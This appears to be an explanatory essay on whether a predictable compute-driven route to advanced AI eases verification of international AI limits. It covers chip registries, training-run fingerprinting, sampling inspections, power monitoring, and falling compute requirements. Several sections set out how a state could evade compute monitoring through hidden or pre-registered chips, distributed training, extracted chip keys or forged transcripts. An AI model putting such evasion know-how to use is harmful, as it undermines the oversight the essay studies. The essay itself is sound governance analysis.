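# Whether a predictable route to advanced AI makes international verification easier

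## What the question asks

Verification is how the parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. For an agreement to limit advanced AI, the difficulty of verification depends on what inspectors can observe, and chips are much easier to count than research ideas. If everyone knows that more capable AI comes from applying established methods with more computing power on established kinds of chips (the "known route"), one government can learn a good deal about what another could be building by counting its chips. It learns much less from the same count if advanced AI might come instead from open-ended research by a few people with a new idea and ordinary equipment. The question is whether a predictable route makes verification easier and, if it does, how much of that advantage remains as methods change.

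Governments may want an answer soon. On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (Choussat and Khoja, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the message. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) describe a fairly modest purpose for verification, which is to let each country pursue shared safety commitments with more confidence that the other is upholding them.

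### How developers make and measure a large model

A large language model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict what comes next in a piece of text. The numbers start out random. During training, a program feeds the model text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), compares each prediction with the token that actually followed, and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over trillions of tokens, and the whole computation is called a training run. Inference is running the finished model with its parameters unchanged.

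A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Most AI chips nonetheless spend their time running models, which is called inference, because so many people use the models at once. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90 percent of its workload. But a training run is the natural thing for an inspector to look for, because it is one job that ties thousands of chips together for weeks or months.

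The size of a run is its total number of FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer. Engineers estimate it with a rule of thumb:

C ≈ 6ND

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because, for every token, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition to compute the model's prediction, and in about four more operations to compute how to adjust that parameter.

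By this rule, training a small model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of text takes 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰), or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its best and perhaps 40 percent of that in practice, so a single chip would finish in about three and a half days, and no inspector would notice. A US executive order of October 2023 (revoked in January 2025) required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A run of that size would take one H100 almost 8,000 years. Thirty thousand H100s would take a little over three months, and they would have to be housed in a data center.

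The rule counts only operations. Two developers can use the same compute C and produce models of quite different ability if one has better data or a better method. Algorithmic efficiency means how little compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, and much of the disagreement over verification is about how fast it improves.

### Three senses of "predictable"

People who call the route to advanced AI predictable may mean that they know its ingredients, can forecast capability from the amount of compute, or can forecast when it will arrive. Someone can hold one of these views and doubt the others.

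The ingredients are data, algorithms and compute, plus skilled people to combine them. Knowing them means knowing what a serious attempt requires and, above all, whether it requires a great deal of compute, as the leading models of the past decade did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) designed a scheme for monitoring training runs. The scheme explicitly assumes that the most capable models will continue to require large-scale training, and Shavit reported "intense disagreement" among researchers about whether they will.

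Compute can be used to forecast one quantity well, a model's error in guessing the next token. This error falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add parameters, data and compute. But governments want to know other things, such as whether a model can break into a power grid, and the curve does not predict them. Sastry and colleagues note that performance on particular tasks can jump without warning. Some researchers attribute part of the suddenness to scoring that gives no credit for nearly correct answers. Others reply that the jumps matter anyway, because nearly correct answers are often useless in practice.

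There is some evidence for a steadier relation between compute and capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) studied the "time horizon" metric of the evaluation group METR, which rates an AI agent by the length of the tasks it can complete, measured in the time a skilled person would take. Both time horizon and training compute grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper derives from a model of how the two are linked that time horizon must grow in proportion to compute. The derivation assumes that spending on compute also drives better methods, which rules out a runaway in methods alone. The paper adds that compute may not keep growing at its present pace through 2030. If it slows, AI capabilities could arrive later than forecast even if the relation between compute and capability holds.

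Forecasters are least sure about dates. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) named their detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, for a single year. They then added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year, that their median estimates were later, and that they do not know exactly when advanced AI will arrive. Several of the same people worked on a sequel, *AI 2040*, in which Larsen, Dean and colleagues (2026) expect companies to succeed in building smarter-than-human AI "within the next 1 to 10 years".

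Verification requires known ingredients, because otherwise inspectors have no basis for choosing what to inspect. The only capability forecast it requires is reasonable confidence that nobody can build a dangerous system with less than some amount of compute. Setting this lower bound takes much less knowledge than predicting which ability will appear at which scale. Verification hardly requires a predicted date. Inspectors who find a forbidden run have to know how many weeks remain before it finishes, and the parties have to know how fast their limits are becoming outdated. Neither has to know the year in which anyone will reach superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

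### What an inspector needs

To check a limit on AI, inspectors need an ingredient that no developer can do without and that outsiders can see and measure. The parties must already have agreed on how much of it is too much. Inspectors also need a way to tell permitted from forbidden use, and violations must come to light early enough for someone to respond.

Compute is the usual candidate for the ingredient. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, gives five reasons: compute is necessary for frontier AI, outsiders can detect it, its owners can exclude others from using it, it can be quantified, and few companies produce it. The other ingredients are harder to control or measure. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Citation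 counts are probably the best available measure of talent, but they favor older researchers and vary by field. Necessity is a different kind of property from the others on the Board's list. A chip's size, power draw and speed are facts about the chip, whereas the need for thousands of chips to build advanced AI depends on the present state of knowledge, which research can change.

Most proposals draw the line at a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which developers must report a run, submit it to monitoring or not begin it. According to Barnett, a threshold works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters to train and any model that someone can train below the threshold is harmless enough to ignore. Shavit notes that governments cannot locate every chip already sold and that a patient cheat might use consumer hardware, so inspectors could not count on catching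 runs below some size. A workable threshold must therefore be above the compute a cheat could get from hidden chips and below the compute needed to train a dangerous model. Better methods reduce the amount needed for a dangerous model, which is why Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, proposes that the parties revise their thresholds over time. If the compute needed for a dangerous model ever falls below what hidden chips can supply, no threshold will work.

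Permitted and forbidden uses are hard to tell apart because the hardware is identical. A training run that produces a medical assistant and one that produces a cyberweapon may differ only in their code and data. Shavit compares the problem to uranium enrichment, where the same types of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if run for longer and in a different arrangement, bomb material. A rule could depend on the total compute of a run, the content of the training data, how much of the training uses a particular technique, or the finished model's test scores. Total compute is the crudest of these measures and probably the least intrusive to check. A finer rule requires a state to disclose more, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even the location or capacity of a data center can reveal strategic secrets.

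Time matters more for AI than for many weapons, because the forbidden product is a file. Barnett notes that the parameters of the largest openly released models take up around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Once a dangerous model exists, its owner can copy it and run it on a handful of chips, and cannot convincingly prove that it has been deleted. Baker argues that states must be able to catch defectors "quickly and reliably", or defection becomes much more likely. For AI, they have to do so before the training run ends. States have some time for that if the run lasts three months on tens of thousands of chips, but very little if it takes a week on a few hundred.

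### If the advance comes from research

The alternative to the known route is a small team trying things out. Its members read, argue, write code and test ideas on small models, and most of what they try fails. A famous success is the Transformer, the 2017 design on which today's language models rest. Sastry and colleagues point out that inventing it took about as much data and compute as researchers already had. A census of chips just before the invention would have looked much the same as one just after.

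An inspector in this world would have to monitor people and what they write down. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. The number who can advance the frontier is still fairly small, so if a government recruited the best of them for a secret program, others might notice their absence. But researchers can move to a country that refuses to cooperate, and a state that bars inspectors from its military data centers will probably bar them from its classified laboratories too. Once AI systems can do the research themselves, monitoring human researchers will accomplish much less.

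Choussat and Khoja go further in their AI Frontiers article. Under what they call Whole-Lab Inspection, American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, work logs, code repositories and records of compute use. These inspectors might well spot a new method during its development, which counting chips could not do. But they could only spot it at the sites they inspect, and a small team with ordinary computers could work anywhere. Treaty drafters can set a compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, but they would struggle to set a similar limit on ideas because there is no obvious unit for measuring how good an idea is.

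Reality may well fall between the two pictures. Barnett describes a spectrum from ordinary improvement in methods to a new paradigm, a way of building AI so different that past relations between compute and capability no longer apply. "Reasoning" models, which get better answers by running for longer, fall somewhere on this spectrum. They use familiar chips, but some of their capability now comes from inference, which a limit on training compute does not cover.

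### The positions

Sastry and colleagues, Shavit and the UN Scientific Advisory Board argue that dependence on large numbers of chips gives inspectors something to count. Others, including Barnett, reply that better methods keep reducing the number of chips a violator needs, even if nobody leaves the known route. Some researchers expect advanced AI to come by a different route, which a limit on large training runs would miss. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose capping the size of training runs and also restricting research that could make the cap useless. Larsen and colleagues would instead make all AI research public and let AI advance slowly, mainly through added compute. Others think the hard part is reaching an agreement at all, which a well-understood route could make harder. Friedman,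 in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that both sides may refuse to sign a deal they can check, because it leaves open who keeps the lead.

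## The case that a known route gives inspectors something to count

A large training run needs a building full of chips that very few factories can make, and it uses as much electricity as a town. People who expect verification to work base most of their case on these facts.

### Why chips

Besides being necessary, compute is easy to detect, withhold and measure, and it comes from few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four of these properties, and data, algorithms and talent high on none. These ratings are judgments based on concrete reasons.

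A big cluster sits in a data center the size of several football fields. The data center can cost billions of dollars and needs permits and an allocation of power. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers of the largest class, above roughly 100 megawatts, existed in 2023. An owner could hide such a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, though nobody had yet demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer.

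Inspectors can audit chip time much as accountants audit money, because a chip that is busy with one job cannot do another, whereas any number of people can use a published algorithm at once. If an owner can prove that a chip spent an hour on a permitted job, it did not spend that hour on a forbidden one. Chips also have known speeds and memory sizes, so inspectors can use a count of chips and hours to set an upper limit on the size of any run.

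The supply chain for advanced chips is also concentrated in a few companies. The UN Scientific Advisory Board estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 percent of the world's most advanced AI chips. TSMC depends in turn on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Shavit reports that in 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at the level that efficient training requires. A government that wanted a secret supply of new chips would need a secret plant and the machines to equip it. But Ansari (2026) warns in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the period in which so few companies control production is already narrowing.

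### How big a threshold run is

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, would keep about 29,000 H100s busy for 100 days. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, puts the power draw of a working H100 at about one kilowatt, including its share of the server, and cooling adds between 30 and 110 percent. The 29,000 chips would therefore draw about 30 megawatts. With efficient cooling, the whole site would draw roughly 40 megawatts, as much as 33,000 American homes. Satellites can readily spot facilities above about 10 megawatts.

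The largest data centers of late 2026 are far bigger than the example run would need. According to *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had about 1,037 megawatts for its computers alone in November, more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The example run would need about 3 percent of that. In *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, Epoch AI projected that another site, Colossus 2, would have the computing power of 1.4 million H100s in 2026. If the whole site could work on one job at the same efficiency, it would finish the run in about two days.

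So a secret site built for the run would be hard to hide, but the same run could be hidden in a known data center, where it would be only a few percent of the workload. Outsiders can learn a lot about the buildings. Epoch AI's public database, *AI data centers*, relies on satellite images and permits. Epoch has estimated that Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, which is still probably about three times what the example requires. But inspectors need to know what the chips are doing to tell whether a forbidden run is under way at such a site.

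### From the factory to the finished run

Inspectors therefore have to account for every chip that could train a model and confirm that the known chips do what their owners have declared. Parshall calls these two jobs completeness and correctness, after the terms in arms control. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the work in much the same way in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND. They separate checking declared uses of compute from checking that there are no undeclared ones.

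Shavit's 2023 scheme is an early and unusually detailed plan for doing both. Monitors watch the production lines and follow each batch of chips through cutting and packaging to its first owner. If chips go missing on the way, the last holder is responsible. Each finished chip has a unique number, and an international directory records its owner and every later sale or loss.

States then declare their data centers and admit inspectors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a version in which inspectors count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. A less intrusive method has each chip answer signals from servers in known places, so that the delay in its reply shows roughly where the chip is. But this requires a secret key inside the chip, and an owner who extracted the key could fake the chip's location.

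Checking what a chip has been doing is harder. In Shavit's design, software built into the chip pauses it at random moments and records a fingerprint of the part of the model in its memory. The fingerprint is a short code that anyone with the original numbers can compute, but nobody can recover the numbers from the code. The developer keeps a transcript of the whole training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector examines a chip, the developer has to produce a transcript of training that would result in the recorded fingerprint. The two sides then repeat a few short stretches of the training on a cluster they both trust and check whether each stretch ends close to the next saved version. The inspector learns how large the run was and whether it followed the rules, without seeing the data.

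One incriminating chip is enough, so inspectors can work from a sample. If a forbidden run uses a fraction q of the registered chips, the chance that s randomly chosen chips all miss it is

(1 − q)ˢ

Suppose the run uses 29,000 of ten million registered chips, a fraction q of 0.0029. Examining about 800 chips then gives a 90 percent chance of including at least one from the run. Shavit's full formula also allows for chips that happened to record nothing at the right time. It covers only runs that reach at least twice the limit, because a fingerprint recorded before a run passes the limit does not prove a violation.

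Inspectors need far fewer samples to catch larger training runs. Shavit calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 chips, they would need about 24,000 samples a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3 (3 × 10²³ FLOP) but only 771 for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world within a month of its end would take about 232 inspectors, if each can check a thousand chips a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 inspectors in 2021. These numbers are probably the best argument that a route through large training runs helps inspectors, although they become less favorable as better methods let smaller runs produce the same model.

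The remaining step is to show that no chip time is missing. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. The owner documents what the chips did, inspectors confirm it, and any chip time left unexplained must be too little for a violation. At a site with a million H100s, the example run would use less than 3 percent of the chip time over its 100 days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for more than 97 percent of the site's chip time, which is a demanding standard for a business that runs thousands of different jobs for its customers.

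### What exists and what does not

RAND's Baker and colleagues group the available methods into six layers. They argue that each layer could verify compliance by itself if fully built, so a cheater would have to defeat all six.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips keep traces of their activity for confidential analysis | Basic versions are common, but verification poses unsolved security problems |
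| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared use | Needs new analysis methods, and the strongest versions need new hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices test whether the declared work adds up, and trusted chips repeat samples of it | Needs new methods, sensors and trusted clusters |
| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Could start soon; effectiveness unclear |
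| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Precedents exist; effectiveness unclear |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human, cyber and signals intelligence | Precedents exist; other parties cannot easily check the findings |

The layers are less independent than they may appear in the table. Taps and sensors can monitor only chips that inspectors know about, so an incomplete directory weakens both. The personnel layers don't have this problem, but how well they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

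Inspectors could begin physical visits almost at once, but most of the technology would come later. Ansari examined 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters inside chips, are the least mature. One estimate in that survey is that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Software that distinguishes AI training from other work has reached 95 percent accuracy with cooperative owners, but nobody has systematically tested it against owners trying to deceive it. The transcripts in Shavit's scheme need a test that forgers can't pass, and researchers had already fooled existing tests.

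A state could also claim that its chips only run finished models. The Alignment Forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training* considers ways to check this at short notice. One way is to account for more than 95 percent of the computation, and the alternatives are about as demanding. According to the post, no known prototype meets any of these standards.

Experts disagree about how long the missing hardware would take to develop. Estimates collected by the UN Scientific Advisory Board run from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, is among the more hopeful. It assumes that methods will improve quickly, that developers will be able to spread training over many sites, and that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. It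 still concludes that states, though unable to verify rules on data centers today, could do so within a few years of serious effort, using special-purpose devices in each data center and a shared facility that both sides have checked.

Scher and Thiergart add that access can often replace technology. Two governments need fewer sealed devices if they let each other's inspectors walk through their data centers and read records. Baker likewise concludes that preparation could reduce the main difficulties to a level that nuclear arms control has managed. Neither argument helps much with a government that refuses access until the confidential methods exist.

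Existing laws have tested part of the idea. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of the compute in the example run. The model's developer then has to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Ansari points out that the Act, like the revoked US order, relies on figures reported by developers, with no independent way to measure them. These laws show that officials can write and administer a compute threshold, but they offer little evidence about whether a government could enforce one on a rival.

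### If the chips are in many places

The best-known objection is that a dangerous run, though it needs a great deal of compute, does not need it all in one place. In ordinary training, all the chips work on the same version of the model and exchange corrections after every batch of data, so developers put them close together. In newer methods, each site trains its own copy for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes, which requires much less communication. Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that this approach, called distributed training, could make training harder to detect and to shut down.

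Scher and Thiergart answer that inspectors should mainly track chips and their supply chain, and worry less about finding secret buildings. If 29,000 chips go missing, they leave the same gap in a directory of chips whether they went to one warehouse or a thousand. This seems right for chips made after monitoring begins, but tracking helps less with chips bought earlier, which may be impossible to trace.

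Another reply is to restrict the clusters that owners may keep without registering them. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues exempts only those smaller than 16 H100-equivalents, so the example run would need some 1,800 such clusters even if distributed training wasted no compute. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes the effect of also limiting a cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes. Parshall explains that each site has to hold a full copy of the model in its chips' memory, so the limit restricts the model's size, and a developer who wants the same performance from a smaller model has to train it for longer. MIRI estimates that the memory limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites.

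More sites mean more purchases to disguise and more people who might talk, so the countermeasures in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) include whistleblowing and forensic accounting alongside chip tracking and limits on clusters. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, though a competent adversary might defeat this. Barnett also suggests that governments could lower the size limit further, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

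Electricity use can also reveal small sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s with cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, about 20 times the average for an American home, so inspectors can rule out ordinary household meters. Most businesses use much less power when they close, so a steady load stands out among them as well. In one measured sample, only 0.8 percent of the buildings averaging more than 50 kilowatts had a load that steady. Chips that share a meter with a much larger user would not show up this way, so inspectors would have to visit a sample of possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, they would make about 30,000 visits a year, similar to the number of workplace safety inspections in the United States.

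There is a precedent in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing power at some 4,000 sites at the peak, each using roughly as much as a 16-chip cluster. The utility compared the power leaving its substations with the power its customers' meters recorded, and reduced annual theft by more than 80 percent. Parshall's analysis is mainly about private violators and leaves out off-grid power. The utility wanted to find the thieves, but a state with a covert project could withhold or falsify the grid data, so foreign inspectors would need their own meters or some other way to check it.

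### Which steps need a known method

Much of this would work for any method that needs large numbers of the same chips. A chip directory, a power meter or an interview with an engineer could expose a big project of an unfamiliar kind about as well as a familiar one. Harack and colleagues similarly predict that control of hardware will stay relevant however AI paradigms change, since AI will always need hardware to run on. That is persuasive as long as the directory covers the hardware being used, but a method that ran well on consumer graphics cards would escape a directory of data-center chips. Compute accounting is fairly general too, because inspectors can repeat part of almost any computation if its owner supplies the program and the data, and if repeated runs give nearly the same result.

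Other steps depend on how developers train models now. Shavit's fingerprints require a neural network whose parameters sit in chip memory and change a little at a time. To make forgery harder, Shavit also suggests that developers commit to their training data before they start, but sees no obvious way to do this for some kinds of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its training data as it goes. Reinforcement learning is now a standard part of building leading models, so this safeguard is incomplete even on the known route. Software that recognizes training by its pattern of power use has a related weakness, because it was trained on past examples.

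Limits on the connections between chips are even more fragile. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside the group and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry the text that a finished model produces but not the corrections that chips exchange during training, so the groups can run models but can't efficiently train a large one together. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* treats distributed training as a threat to the "core assumption" behind such limits because it reduces the communication that training requires. The memory limit on unregistered clusters is similarly vulnerable because it depends on every site needing a complete copy of the model.

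The threshold depends most on a known method. RAND's Baker and colleagues note that even if inspectors can prove that a training run stayed below a limit on operations, someone still has to show separately that the limit addresses the danger. Whether it does depends on how much compute a dangerous model needs, which inspectors cannot learn by counting chips.

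## The case that better methods leave less to count

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year, even when developers stay on the known route. In 2017 it cost more than $1,000 to train a program that could recognize 93 percent of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard image collection. By 2021 it cost $5. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on training GPT-3 in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic said it could match the model for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, collected these examples to show a problem with rules that set a fixed limit in FLOP, since the models people can build below the limit keep improving.

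### What a falling requirement does to a threshold

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A budget of i dollars buys f_h(i) operations, and those operations buy performance, so that

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here p is the model's performance, f_h depends on the price of chips and f_a on algorithmic efficiency. Cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms both have an access effect, meaning more people can afford a given level of performance, and a performance effect, meaning everyone gets better performance from the same budget. Tucker and colleagues (2020) drew the same distinction earlier for methods that need less data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*.

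Both effects weaken a compute threshold. The access effect lets a violator reach a forbidden capability with fewer hidden chips. The performance effect lets a developer who obeys the rule train a more capable model just under the limit each year. Barnett concludes that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, which would eventually cover clusters too small to monitor. *The Closing Window* describes an end point at which a single consumer graphics card can train a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates continued progress in methods as "almost impossible" to reverse, and losing track of existing chips as "difficult".

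Lowering a threshold also increases the number of models that exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that, by the end of 2028, developers will have trained 81 models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and 165 with more than 10²⁵. These are median forecasts for a world without a treaty, and the number of models added each year keeps growing. A regulator who lowered the limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP would have about twice as many models to examine, most of them probably harmless.

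*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) raises the more basic objection that compute is a poor guide to risk. Small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, with 176 billion. On a public leaderboard, the best daily scores among models of 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from an average of about 39 percent to 77 percent in two years. These comparisons somewhat overstate the point because they count parameters rather than compute, and by the rule C ≈ 6ND a small model trained on enough text can use as much compute as a larger one. But Hooker also lists techniques that improve a model while adding little to its training compute, such as letting it search for information, read longer documents or learn from a stronger model's answers.

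Some of Hooker's objections concern careless drafting. The revoked US order set a lower limit, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a developer could avoid it by keeping biological data just under half of the total. It was also unclear how to count compute when one company continues training another company's model. Treaty drafters could fix such gaps, but they could do much less about the fall in the compute needed for a given capability. Hooker's proposed remedy, a threshold that adjusts each year to a percentile of the models released that year, combined with other measures of risk, would not help them. It would suit a regulator who wants to examine the leading models. In a treaty, it could raise the limit when it needs to fall, because the leading models have been using more compute each year while a model of fixed capability needs less.

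In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend thresholds as "one tool among many" that regulators will have to update. They also see promise in a limit on "effective compute", which is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency over a reference method. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP with a method ten times as efficient as the reference would count as 10²⁶. Such a limit would not have to fall as methods improved. But inspectors would need to know which method a developer used and how much compute it saved, and Pilz and colleagues note that leading companies have become reluctant to publish even basic details of their methods.

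### The reply that efficiency helps the largest developers too

Better methods also help whoever has the most compute. Pilz and colleagues consider a large investor, a mid-sized company and an individual, each with a constant budget. As methods improve, all three can train better models, but the large investor reaches every new capability first. In practice, the largest developers have also raised their budgets faster than others and kept some of their discoveries to themselves, which widens their lead. Dangerous capabilities would therefore probably appear first in a few companies that a government can watch. This could leave time to prepare before others catch up, for instance by using the stronger models to find and fix software vulnerabilities before weaker models can exploit them.

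By the paper's own account, this fails under some conditions. Where performance has a ceiling, the leaders stop improving and everyone else catches up, as happened with programs that read handwritten digits. In some fields, perhaps including biotechnology, attackers may have so great an advantage that a better model helps the defender little.

The reply holds only if the leaders keep advancing, and a treaty that caps large runs could stop them. If the largest developers stop at the cap, none of them will discover the next dangerous capability ahead of a covert project. They would still have a real advantage in defense, because they would keep their existing models and have far more chips to run them on. But Pilz and colleagues expect that during a long pause the access effect would let more and more groups develop dangerous models, and they conclude that even global coordination and strict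 oversight of compute might not fully control the spread. Their reply therefore supports supervising the largest developers more strongly than it supports expecting a fixed cap to last.

### How many years a threshold lasts

Let R be the compute needed for a dangerous model divided by the compute that can escape monitoring, and let g be the factor by which methods improve each year. After t years the requirement has fallen by a factor of gᵗ. The threshold stops working when gᵗ equals R, so the time left is

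t = ln R ÷ ln g

Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, or 29,000 H100s running for 100 days, and that a state could hide 290 H100s for that long. That is about 18 clusters of 16 chips, and it makes R 100. Barnett cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The threshold lasts 4.2 years at 3× a year, 2 years at 10×, and 1.1 years at 60×. A single H100 would be enough only when R is 29,000, which takes 9.4, 4.5 and 2.5 years at the same rates. Barnett's end point would come a little later, because a consumer card is slower than an H100.

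Because the delay grows only with the logarithm of R, better inspection adds less time than one might hope. If inspectors find nine-tenths of the hidden chips, R grows tenfold, but this adds only 2.1 years if methods improve 3× a year and one year if they improve 10×. A violator can shorten the delay by running the chips longer or by buying more outside the directory. Running the same 290 chips for a year instead of 100 days cuts the delay from 4.2 years to about 3. Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years. Combined with a 3× annual improvement in methods, that rate would cut the delay to 3.2 years for a violator with a constant budget.

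These periods are short compared with the five and a half to eight years that on-chip monitoring would take, according to the estimate in Ansari's survey. A 100-fold gap would last five and a half years only if methods improved by less than about 2.3× a year.

However, nobody knows R. Barnett stresses that researchers cannot say in advance what a model will be able to do, or how much untracked hardware is too much, so governments may learn only afterwards that the gap has closed. Researchers have at least tried to measure g.

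### Estimates from models that companies have released

The standard estimate of past algorithmic progress comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. This is an efficiency gain of 2.8× a year, usually rounded to 3×, and 22,000× over the whole period. With updated data, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The calculation assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, which is false. Parker Whitfill has argued that this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

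Barnett's upper figure comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher took models from 2023 to 2025, selected those that had reached a given capability with less compute than any before them, and fitted a line to them to estimate how fast the compute requirement fell. The slope varies by capability level, with a weighted average of about 60× a year and a median of 16×. In comments on the post, Scher prefers the median because a few unusual models, such as xAI's Grok 3, affect it less. Scher's forecast for the following year was about 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. The 1.1-year answer therefore depends on the choice of models and how their slopes are averaged, and Scher's own forecast would give about a year and a half.

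Two other studies from late 2025 used different data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on a common scale so that models can be compared even if they were never given the same test. Its main estimate is 6× a year, and two alternative calculations gave 10× and 20×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running models fell by 5× to 10× a year for a given test score. The figure drops to about 3× a year when the analysis includes only openly released models, to remove the effects of competition, and adjusts for cheaper hardware. But this measures how efficiently models run, and a threshold depends on how efficiently they train.

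In February 2026 Anson Ho, an author of the 2024 study, reviewed this work in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess was now an improvement of 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 50×. At the rates in that interval, closing a hundredfold gap would take between 1.2 and 6.6 years. Ho called the evidence "pretty shoddy". Companies rarely disclose their training compute, and they can tune models to do well on popular tests. Almost no public data exist on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or reason at length. Extrapolating from a handful of models can also give absurd results. GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with roughly a fifth of the compute, which would imply an improvement of more than 200 million times a year.

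Ho found even the moderate estimates puzzling. If efficiency rose 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years after GPT-2, should have been about a million times as efficient as GPT-2. But the two designs do not look different enough to explain such a large gain.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the missing improvement by training small language models and swapping out one modern component at a time. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested changes together reduced it by 7.9×, less than the 21.7× obtained by multiplying the separate savings. The team then included published estimates for untested changes, such as better data and better ways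 of splitting text into tokens. The total was still under 100×, far below 22,000×.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest this is because some improvements save more compute in large runs than in small ones. They trained two designs at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters: the Transformer and the LSTM, the usual design for language models before it, which reads text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy error level, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023, gives a 352-fold saving.

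This follows from the shape of the scaling laws. Suppose that error, above some minimum, falls in proportion to C^(−α) with the old method and C^(−β) with the new one, where β is larger. Let f(C) be the saving, so that the new method with compute C/f(C) matches the old method with compute C. Setting the two errors equal gives

f(C) ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

The saving therefore grows with the size of the run. If α and β were equal, the exponent would be zero and everyone would save the same fraction.

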